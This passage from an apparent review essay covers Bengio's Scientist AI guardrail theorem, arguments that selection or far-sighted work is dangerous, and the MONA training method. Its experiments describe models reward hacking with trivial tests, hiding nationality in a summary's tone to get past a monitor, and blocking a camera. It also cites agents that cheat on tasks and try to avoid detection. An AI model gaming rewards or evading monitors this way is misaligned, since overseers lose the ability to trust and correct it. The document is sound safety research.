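That is hardest to ensure for safety questions, where it matters most. Many of them concern people, such as what somebody intends or whether a plan would hurt anyone, while verified facts come mainly from mathematics, software and measurement. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts serve mostly to teach the network the factual form, which it can then apply to subjects that have no verified facts. If the network fails to apply the form to those subjects, he expects it to give cautious answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

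A worse failure is that the predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X". It would then repeat its sources' mistakes with confidence. Bengio and colleagues argue that this reading would explain the data less efficiently, because a single fact can account for many reports across sources and languages. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by asking the predictor about the same claim in both forms and comparing the answers. They specify what the relabelling must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

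### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates to the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. Developers may keep the version that best fits the fixed dataset, but not the one whose forecasts did best after release, because a forecast can come true because it changed events. Developers can add observations made after release to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records.

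The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Take the forecast of a falling share price that sets off selling. Scientist AI would treat publication as an action and ask how likely a fall is if a particular forecast q goes out. Each q has its own correct answer, so training gives the predictor no reason to prefer one. A forecast is consistent with its own effects if

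q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" marks something that someone makes happen, as opposed to something that someone observes. Sometimes several forecasts qualify. If voters will elect whichever candidate the system names, it could correctly name either. Software outside the network then chooses by an explicit rule, such as taking the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance as a symmetry. Future outcomes can be relabelled without changing the past or any prior probabilities, for example by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A training rule that favored predictors for bringing about heads would fail, because the swap would reverse which predictors it favored.

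One of their examples shows what this can and can't prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next move will be up, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the number by choosing which probability to publish. If its answers share the setup's symmetry between up and down, it can't push the number toward +5 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally toward −5 from the mirror-image points. It could still push the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained network with uneven errors would almost certainly violate it.

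### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the outer software uses the predictor to estimate how likely a designated harm is if the answer is released and if it is not. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the software withholds the answer.

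The formal rule compares log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an event of probability p. If an answer raised the probability of harm from 1% to 30%, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 3.7. The software withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by at least a threshold set by the developers.

The same network produces each answer and estimates that answer's risk, so a predictor with a hidden goal could get harmful answers released by understating their risks. The main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

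### The theorem

Bengio and colleagues consider a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. The limit applies to the whole deployment, and they measure the increase using the ideal posterior P_n.

They then sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so that the predictors in a band are about equally far from P_n overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training,

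probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the dangerous share is at most C × R within each band, and therefore also on average over all bands. The proof also assumes that training never produces a kind of predictor that had zero probability at the start. Showing that C and R are small is harder than proving the bound.

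The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Harming them gradually might take 100 dangerous replies to each user, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

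The argument for a small C is that the penalty for each wrong estimate doesn't depend on what a pattern of wrong estimates would cause, so training never rewards the harm itself. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it favors for other reasons.

### Which assumptions carry the weight

Bengio and colleagues get the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ by assuming, only for illustration, that errors are independent. A neural network's errors are rarely independent, because all its answers come from the same weights. If one predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it underrate every slow-acting harm, R is at least one in a million, however many replies the harm requires. The bound might still be useful, but it would be much weaker than the illustration suggests.

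Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do without incredible luck. This is reassuring about typical random networks, which know nothing, but R is the worst case over all bands, including the low-loss bands that training aims for. A random network that happened to predict that well would already be highly capable, and nobody knows what share of such networks would be dangerous. Researchers can hardly sample them, since random weights almost never produce such a network. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. The search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

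C is just as uncertain. Suppose R is 10⁻¹², but training turns one predictor in a hundred into a learned optimizer that conceals a harmful goal. C is then at least 10¹⁰, and the theorem holds but offers no protection. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious way for this to happen, but it doesn't give a value for C, and the proof doesn't use it. Training could still favor inner search because searching helps a network predict.

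Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimizer would either show up in the system's written explanations or have to maintain a pattern of errors, which would raise the system's training loss. That increase could be tiny, however. If questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight and the optimizer lies on one in 10,000 of them, its lies affect only a millionth of the total weight.

Breaking consequence invariance a little does limited damage. Suppose a developer keeps whichever of eight saved networks had the best results after release. This can make a dangerous choice at most eight times as likely, just as best-of-N sampling can make a bad output at most N times as likely. If the developer repeats this for ten generations, training each time from the last winner, the factor could reach about a billion, and reinforcement learning on results has no fixed limit at all.

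Other assumptions concern the target, P_n, because even a perfect copy of it is safe only if the guardrail works well with it. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but small risks add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01, the total increase is 10, which raises the probability of H from one in a million to about 2%. P_n may also miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, and a biased choice of data or prior would bias it. Bengio and colleagues assume that the full deployment under P_n stays within the limit, and leave developers to check this for each use.

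They also offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches P_n, so if P_n is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This result needs neither C nor R, but it doesn't guarantee safety at any particular stage of training.

### A generator and a neutral estimator

A predictor only scores statements it receives, so something else has to come up with them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. According to the paper, only the estimator needs to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them fairly.

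This is a form of external selection, with the estimator as the selector. Unlike best-of-N, the later and more detailed design averages over hypotheses instead of keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the question is whether a drug will work, and the generator proposes that the disease depends on a certain protein. The estimator gives this hypothesis a probability of 70%, and gives the drug a 90% chance of working if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A far-fetched hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% could move the answer by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas in best-of-N a single error by the selector can decide the result.

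Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited verifier can safely use help from a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison is only partly apt, because those verifiers are mathematically guaranteed to almost never accept a false proof, and a neural estimator has no such guarantee. A generator trained to get high estimates could learn the estimator's weak points. The division is safer if the generator's training rewards something else, and in the later design the generator proposes statements that help explain the data.

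People can also read the generator's hypotheses, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect than a bare score. But the estimator's probabilities still come from its weights, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear as statements in natural language.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Critics of earlier versions said it would be too easy to turn the predictor into an agent, much as Hudson had said of predictors in general. Bengio now plans to do this because companies want agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It would learn this without reinforcement learning, from records of what people and AI agents did and what happened next. It could also choose experiments by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, subject to the same check for harm.

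Selecting outputs for their effects creates an incentive to exploit any error in the guardrail that checks them for safety. Bengio worries that a clever policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves if the two are trained separately. He calls the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

His solution is to train both parts together in one network, which would also estimate how reliable its answers are. The system would reject an action if the guardrail's estimate of the action's risk was unreliable, and training would avoid optimizing the policy in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. This moves some of the optimization back into the weights, since the network would learn which actions to take.

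Uncertainty estimates don't help when the network is confidently wrong. Bengio said that his guarantee doesn't formally depend on these estimates and that the mathematics for the predictor can be reused for the agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theorem in July, still described agents as a direction of current research.

The published theorem covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of any agent built around it, deployments in which several predictors interact, deliberate misuse, attacks through specially written queries, and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. An honest predictor could give accurate forecasts to a dangerous agent. Training the predictor itself on feedback from its actions would bring back the pressure toward hidden goals that the design tries to remove.

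LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. This use is closer to the adversarial case than Bengio's own agent would be, because LawZero wouldn't control how those agents were trained. Bengio expects such a guardrail to reduce the risk somewhat and allow more time to develop the full design.

### Objections, cost and timing

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the theorem, raises two main concerns: that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. The theorem answers part of the first concern by stating exactly what has to be true, but the work behind it hasn't yet shown that R is small for any specific harm. Bengio's plan to build an agent makes the second concern more pressing.

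Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics also expect the design to be less sound in practice than on paper, and to arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing quickly and is expensive to match. He asked Bengio why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it could be more capable than current models, as Bengio believes. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition left companies little time to consider a new method. He expects Scientist AI to gain an advantage from more structured reasoning and from learning causal relationships, which stay the same when circumstances change, but this prediction still needs to be tested experimentally.

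Wiblin suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would double the computing bill. Bengio said this was roughly right, but that using a second large language model as a monitor also doubles the bill. He thought a guardrail specialized in predicting harm could be smaller. A full Scientist AI agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which would cost billions of dollars.

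LawZero has far less. By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. In July it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026), and in September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Bengio thinks hundreds of millions is enough for a proof of concept, which he hopes will persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest.

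To address concerns about timing, Bengio proposes working in stages. LawZero can continue training an existing language model with the new data format and objective, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, because a pretrained model may already contain the goals the method is supposed to prevent. Bengio thinks the result would probably still be more honest than current models.

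Wiblin also questioned the priority, arguing that if patching current systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would achieve four times as much as cutting it from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that researchers should do both, and that even a 1% risk is unacceptable to him.

LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to continue training a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as training proceeds. In both kinds of experiment, it needs to show that the model stays capable, which has already proved difficult to measure. In LawZero's early tests, most open-weight models scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks.

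According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, the system was still being built. No results from a prototype appear to have been published.

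## The objection that selection is dangerous wherever it happens

The proposals so far try to keep goals out of the network. Some critics think this targets the wrong source of danger. In their view, a plan that achieves something very difficult is likely to be dangerous because of what success requires, whether or not the system that produced it has goals.

### A dangerous plan from a harmless model

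The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its pessimism about AI alignment, makes the point with a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would succeed in creating fast software copies of human brains. MIRI expects carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. A task this hard requires knowledge and technology that make many other things possible. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes anyone who might interfere, and people both use resources and interfere. MIRI grants that some successful plans are safe, but thinks they are rare.

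This is rejection sampling with an unusual generator that draws from all writable plans. A predictor of human text mostly proposes the kinds of plans people propose, few of which involve wiping out humanity. MIRI doubts that this resemblance would last. It argues that a network that imitated people well enough to do such work would probably be an alien optimization process that happened to be good at imitation. But this claim concerns what training puts into the weights, so it goes beyond the danger of selection itself.

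Hard selection can be dangerous even with a humanlike generator. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous, and dangerous plans always succeed. If safe plans succeed one time in 10, about one successful plan in 100,000 is dangerous. If safe plans succeed one time in 10 million, ten of every eleven successful plans are dangerous. In the second case, a search of 1,000 plans has about a 1 in 900 chance of finding a successful one, while a search of a million plans has about a 2 in 3 chance.

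Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) is the best-known version of the argument. The model in the story only predicts text. It has no wants and no memory, and each run amounts to perhaps ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

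The model could give this answer without a hidden motive, because training made it good at answering questions and a program that tries many ideas is a good answer to this one.

The user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac describes what might happen if they did. It might crash, or place a huge number of orders. Or one of the queries might return code that improves the script, for example by including the time remaining in later queries. Those queries could improve it further, and copies could spread across the available computers. One branch starts to record its results in a database, becomes far better coordinated than the others, and shuts them down. The result is a powerful paperclip optimizer, although the model's weights have never changed and nobody trained it to build one. Veedrac argues that the underlying danger is optimization, and that agents are only the means by which it does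 harm.

The story is awkward for external selection, which also combines a frozen model with search code outside the weights. The main difference is that proponents want people to write and understand that code, whereas in the story the model writes it and its later outputs rewrite it. When a reader asked how one branch could shut down the others, Veedrac answered that all the programs run with the same permissions, so any of them can stop the rest. The disaster therefore depends on somebody running unreviewed code without isolating it. Isolation would block this route, but Veedrac expects others. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. Even if the user wants only advice on running a factory, good enough advice might lead to self-replicating machines that somebody else could misuse.

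Another commenter objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. If someone measures a piece of wood to atomic precision, the result is just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, but said this is because the range of possible answers is narrow. The shortest program that would get the measurement made comes from a much wider range, and running it could have many kinds of side effects.

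That concession supports the best reply to the argument, which is that the danger depends on what is being selected for, how wide a range of outputs is covered and how strong the selection is, and people set all three. GenCorrect searches up to 200 contest programs at a time for ones that score points. The paperclip script accepts any action and has no limit on attempts.

These limits are hard to set well, because nobody knows how ambitious a request can become before most of the successful plans are dangerous, and the most valuable requests tend to be broad and difficult. Some people will also want dangerous outputs, and a selector that follows its user's instructions perfectly does not protect against a user who asks for a weapon. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is the raw power it gives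 people, including easier access to dangerous technologies.

### Far-sighted work from a myopic system

A different objection is that developers cannot make AI powerful without making it dangerous, because valuable work requires reasoning about distant consequences. The fullest exchange on this concerns myopic systems. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, started it with *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). His plan began with finding a simple kind of system that could do everything developers want from advanced AI but would never act deceptively. His best guess was a system whose objective covers only its own next action.

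The running example was a model that tries to give the answer HCH would give. HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared this step to belling the cat, the task in the fable that no mouse can carry out. He argued that preventing a catastrophe might require an AI to design molecular machinery with coherent effects over hours and days. Calling the AI's parts myopic would not change this, he said, because the far-sighted thing is "the actual work and actual problem being solved".

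A commenter, TekhneMakre, restated this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans would bring about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. If all its parts are myopic, the parts do that reasoning together. Yudkowsky replied, "Endorsed." Another commenter, TurnTrout, explained why the law seems true. Someone who always reaches the store, even when one of the two roads there may be closed, has to act differently depending on which road is closed. A plan to change the world would face many such obstacles, and whatever carries it out has to respond to each of them.

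The law applies to external selection too. If ordinary code chooses among a predictor's plans based on their predicted effects a year from now, the whole system plans a year ahead, even if nothing in the weights does.

A commenter called dxu turned the law into a dilemma about training a myopic model to imitate a far-sighted process. Either the model fails to learn what makes the process useful, or it reproduces the whole process, including whatever made it dangerous. On this view, deception is one of those dangers, because it comes from the same reasoning about consequences that makes the process useful.

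dxu offered this dilemma as "my model of Eliezer" and warned that parts of it might not match the real one, though people often attribute it to Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky's own comments in the thread support the premise about far-sighted work, but he made a different objection to imitation. He expected the world to end many years before anyone could make a faithful copy of a trustworthy person, and imperfect copies to kill people once they did vast amounts of work. He added that extreme enough uses would break even a faithful copy, but thought schemes like HCH would fail long before that.

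Hubinger accepted that the model would have to reason about distant consequences, but denied that this made it dangerous. A model that imitates HCH would forecast the effects of its answer only to work out what HCH would say. It would not be trying to produce those effects, so it would have no reason of its own to deceive anyone. Hubinger cared about myopia only in this sense. If HCH itself would deceive people, an accurate imitator would too, and the solution is to imitate something that wouldn't. Developers need the imitator because HCH would be far too slow to run directly.

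With this answer, the difficulty becomes choosing something to imitate that is both trustworthy and capable enough to matter. Hubinger suspected that HCH was too weak for the most important tasks and suggested more powerful objectives that still concern only the next output. One was to score each hypothesis by multiplying HCH's estimate of its initial plausibility by how well it predicts the data, then output the hypothesis with the highest score. dxu replied that this only moves the problem to an earlier step.

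Their dispute is easiest to see in LCDT, a decision rule under which a system assumes its actions cannot influence other agents. Hubinger offered LCDT as proof that a safe imitator of HCH is possible in principle. Joe Collman agreed that it removes the bad incentives, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful. HCH is made of agents, so a system that simulated it under this rule would reason badly about parts of its own simulation. If Collman is right, LCDT is safe but too weak, which is the first side of dxu's dilemma.

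The objection is weaker when the process to imitate is ordinary people at work. As johnswentworth pointed out in the same thread, an accurate imitation of people doing alignment research is about as safe as those people, and it may have more time to work. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further and try to rebut six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, two of which come from Yudkowsky. But imitation limits ability, since according to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to do better than the people it learned from. A predictor might do better by predicting people more capable than any in its data, but it then risks predicting a dangerous AI instead.

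Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested leaving the far-sighted reasoning to people. Engineers could search by brute force through arrangements of 100 atoms for the one that transfers torque most efficiently, run a similar search for the smallest working logic gate, and then rebuild an existing microprocessor design from those gates. This is external selection in its simplest form, and it satisfies the conservation law without a far-sighted AI. It is slow, because people have to divide the whole problem into narrow questions. Hobson would also keep the searches small, since a search over a trillion atoms might find an arrangement that is itself an optimizer.

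### What a readable rule selects for

Proponents value external selection partly because people can read the selection rule, but a clear rule can still favor things nobody intended.

Suppose a developer gives a model a programming task along with ten tests, draws 1,000 programs, and keeps those that pass. On an easy task, 20 programs might solve the problem, while five just store the ten expected answers. On a hard task, only one might solve it, while the same five cheat:

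| Task | Real solutions | Programs that store the answers | Cheats among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Hard | 1 | 5 | 83% |

Both rows use the same rule, "passes the tests". What the rule selects for also depends on which programs the model tends to write and how hard the task is, and nobody can learn either from the rule. The agent in the maze with red doors posed a similar problem, because its training rewarded seeking doors and seeking red things equally.

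One reply is that people can read the programs that survive selection as well as the rule that selects them. A comment by leogao on Hubinger's post helps explain why this might work. If a model isn't trying to deceive its developers, they can spot unwanted behavior fairly easily, because it is much harder to escape notice by luck than on purpose. For example, if a program stores ten answers, a reader can usually see them.

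This protection weakens if the developer uses the review to select programs. Suppose a reviewer catches four of the five cheats on the hard task, and the developer discards whatever the reviewer rejects. That leaves one real solution and the one cheat the reviewer couldn't recognize. If there had been no real solution, the developer might have kept drawing programs until one passed both the tests and the review, and that program would often be another cheat the reviewer couldn't recognize. This process selects for cheats that look like real solutions, even without any intent to deceive. A developer can detect this with a further check that isn't used to choose programs. That check is no longer independent if the developer keeps drawing programs until one passes it.

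Reading the candidates that survive selection is practical for short programs. It is much less practical for a plan to reorganize a supply chain over several years, where the harmful step may look ordinary to every reader.

When the selector is a trained model, as in the system of Samadi and colleagues, people can't read even the rule it uses to choose. Asking the selector for reasons helps only if the reasons it writes are the ones that determined its verdict.

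Developers still have a record of every candidate and verdict, and they can experiment on the selector. For example, they could delete the comments from a losing program and run the comparison again. If the program now wins, although it computes the same thing, the selector is responding to something other than correctness. They can also run a sample of the winners against tests the selector had no access to. These experiments expose only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. Finding the rest would require understanding how the selector works internally, and MIRI wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to verify that a powerful system even has an internal representation of the goal its developers intended.

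A trained selector might have a hidden goal of its own, but it could pursue that goal only by choosing among the candidates it receives. This limits how much it can raise the probability of a bad output, as it does for any best-of-N selector.

### The same objections to end-to-end training

Together, the arguments show that moving a search out of the weights does not make its results safe. The developer still has to limit what the search selects for, know which part of the system does the long-range planning, and check the results against information the selector didn't use.

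None of them shows that external selection is worse than end-to-end training. Reinforcement learning on the outcome of a whole task also favors whatever succeeds, and a model trained that way could write Veedrac's script too. Far-sighted tasks require far-sighted reasoning under either method. A reward for passing tests is as easy to read as the filter and favors the same cheating programs. The filter lets five of them through but does not change the model, whereas training on that reward makes the model more likely to write such programs in the future.

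## The case for training the agent and limiting what training rewards

Many safety researchers expect developers to keep training models on results, because this produces capable systems. They think that some optimization will enter the weights in any case and that safety work should control what the training rewards.

### Shlegeris on training with human feedback

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made an early case for this view in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022). He does not think RLHF with unaided human raters is a promising way to align powerful AI. Raters often can't tell whether an action is good, and when they are wrong, training selects for models that deceive them. Even perfect feedback would not stop a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

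But Shlegeris doubts that the alternatives are safer. Like RLHF, prompting and best-of-N get a pretrained model to use its abilities. He thinks RLHF is probably safer than prompting because it draws out more of those abilities, so a less capable model can do the same work. A critic later made much the same argument against Hudson's plan to rely on predictors. Shlegeris also sees no competitive way to avoid training on a reward signal, because he considers such training basically all of machine learning.

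The commenter davidad objected that filtering keeps more of the link between looking good and being good. Shlegeris replied with a model of RLHF that includes a KL penalty, so his argument is strongest for light training on single responses. It applies less to long reinforcement learning on many-step tasks, where an early action can change how a grader scores a later one.

### Rewarding the process

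Process-based supervision is one attempt to make such training safer. Developers reward each step as well as the final result, for example by having a rater mark every line of a mathematical solution. They hope the agent will learn a sound method and not just a way to reach a high score.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gap in this plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for all the later reward it helps produce. An agent with step-by-step rewards therefore learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final score, even if the score is high for the wrong reason.

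The Google DeepMind researchers call the result multi-step reward hacking. It involves at least two steps that earn the high score only in combination. It can be much harder to detect than a single bad action, because each step may look harmless and an early one may corrupt the evidence that the overseer uses later.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It changes how training assigns credit. At step t of a task that ends at step T, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected value of

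r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every later reward and favors the action with the highest value of

r_I(t) + r_A(t)

The immediate reward, r_I, is whatever the environment or a grader awards for the step itself. The approval term, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but must not base the estimate on what the action led to. Developers can train this way by recording a whole task, splitting the record into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward and applying the usual update.

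Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The grader gives 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of them that the program passes. The agent's program would pass 60% of the tests if they were thorough and all of them if they were trivial.

| First step | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to the first step, ordinary (γ = 1) | Credit to the first step, MONA |
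|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the trivial tests more than the thorough ones. MONA rewards both equally, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier. MONA would reward the thorough tests more only if the overseer's approval took thoroughness into account.

This works even if the overseer has never thought of the scheme. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that starts sending ransomware, and a scanner that catches the malicious code. Under ordinary training against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, since that leads to more profit. Under MONA, the agent would be rewarded for compressing the code only if this looked useful to the overseer when the agent chose to do it, and the overseer has no reason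 to approve.

A theorem states this in terms of incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and that thing can affect its reward. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result and the two rewards for the action. One of these rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to make the overseer think a bad action is good.

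MONA fits the conservation law from the debate over myopic systems, which holds that far-sighted work requires far-sighted reasoning somewhere. Training puts the optimization of single steps into the weights, while the overseer, outside the network, judges which steps lead to useful results. The agent may be able to think far ahead, but training doesn't reward it for plans whose value the overseer can't see.

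The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a model could still carry out a multi-step hack because of a character it acquired in some other way. It could also find the first step of a hack by luck, if that step earned a high immediate reward.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, each designed to allow a multi-step hack. In the two language-model settings, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

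The first setting resembles the table above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, less a small penalty for length. (The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.)

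After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list that was already sorted, so its program passed by returning the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached the higher measured reward, but MONA scored higher on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

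In the second setting, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had biased the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow predicted that decision only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

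The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, although monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. It praised the low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English woman had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed.

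In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the ordinary agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment is good evidence that training on outcomes can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

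The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, and the researchers want the agent to push in just one. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the published results for agents with neural networks. Ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behavior 7.7% of the time, while MONA produced the hack 0% of the time and the intended behavior 99.9%.

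MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out always using it, so it does more than keep agents from discovering hacks. However, the researchers computed the overseer's approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which is an unusual advantage. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do well, and looking too far ahead brought the hack back. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

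### What MONA gives up

In these settings the reward was wrong, so an agent that pursued it less effectively did better by the standard that mattered. When the reward is right, MONA can only make the agent perform worse. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved of it.

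How much reward MONA loses relative to ordinary training depends on the overseer. If the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. MONA can exceed its overseer, unlike pure imitation, because the agent compares all available actions by the reward the expert would earn after them. Ordinary training will still typically earn more. MONA would lose nothing if approval were based on the best possible policy, but an overseer who knew that policy would have little need for the agent.

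MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write a program that stores the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that an overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. This advice is hard to apply to models that reason at length. The model that Ficek and colleagues trained received one verdict on all its work on a problem. If all that work counts as one step, MONA doesn't limit the planning inside it, but if each paragraph counts as a step, somebody has to judge every paragraph.

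Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacks before the hacks did serious harm. That assumption is harder to rely on given the agents Bengio described in September 2026, which cheated on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Ordinary RLHF for chatbots already resembles MONA, because people usually rate one response at a time. Developers would have to give something up when they train agents on multi-step tasks.

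### When the overseer brings the problem back

An overseer can't personally judge every step of a large training run, so developers would want to automate the approval. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safest approach is to approve an action based on whether it would help the overseer finish the task. A less restrictive approach, which they expect will often be the right one, is to judge how useful the action looks if the agent carries on from there. Each further move toward basing approval on actual outcomes brings back some of the incentives of ordinary training. An overseer who waits for the final result and rewards the earlier steps accordingly has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

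Freezing a model's weights doesn't protect it from another model that trains against its decisions, as the researchers showed in the loan setting. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval, instead of judging the summary by how it looked. The hack returned, and the agent learned which tone made the frozen model accept or reject an applicant, although the two had never trained together.

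A prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals nationality and correctly bet that the agent will score well. The overseer would see only a high price and would unknowingly reward the hack.

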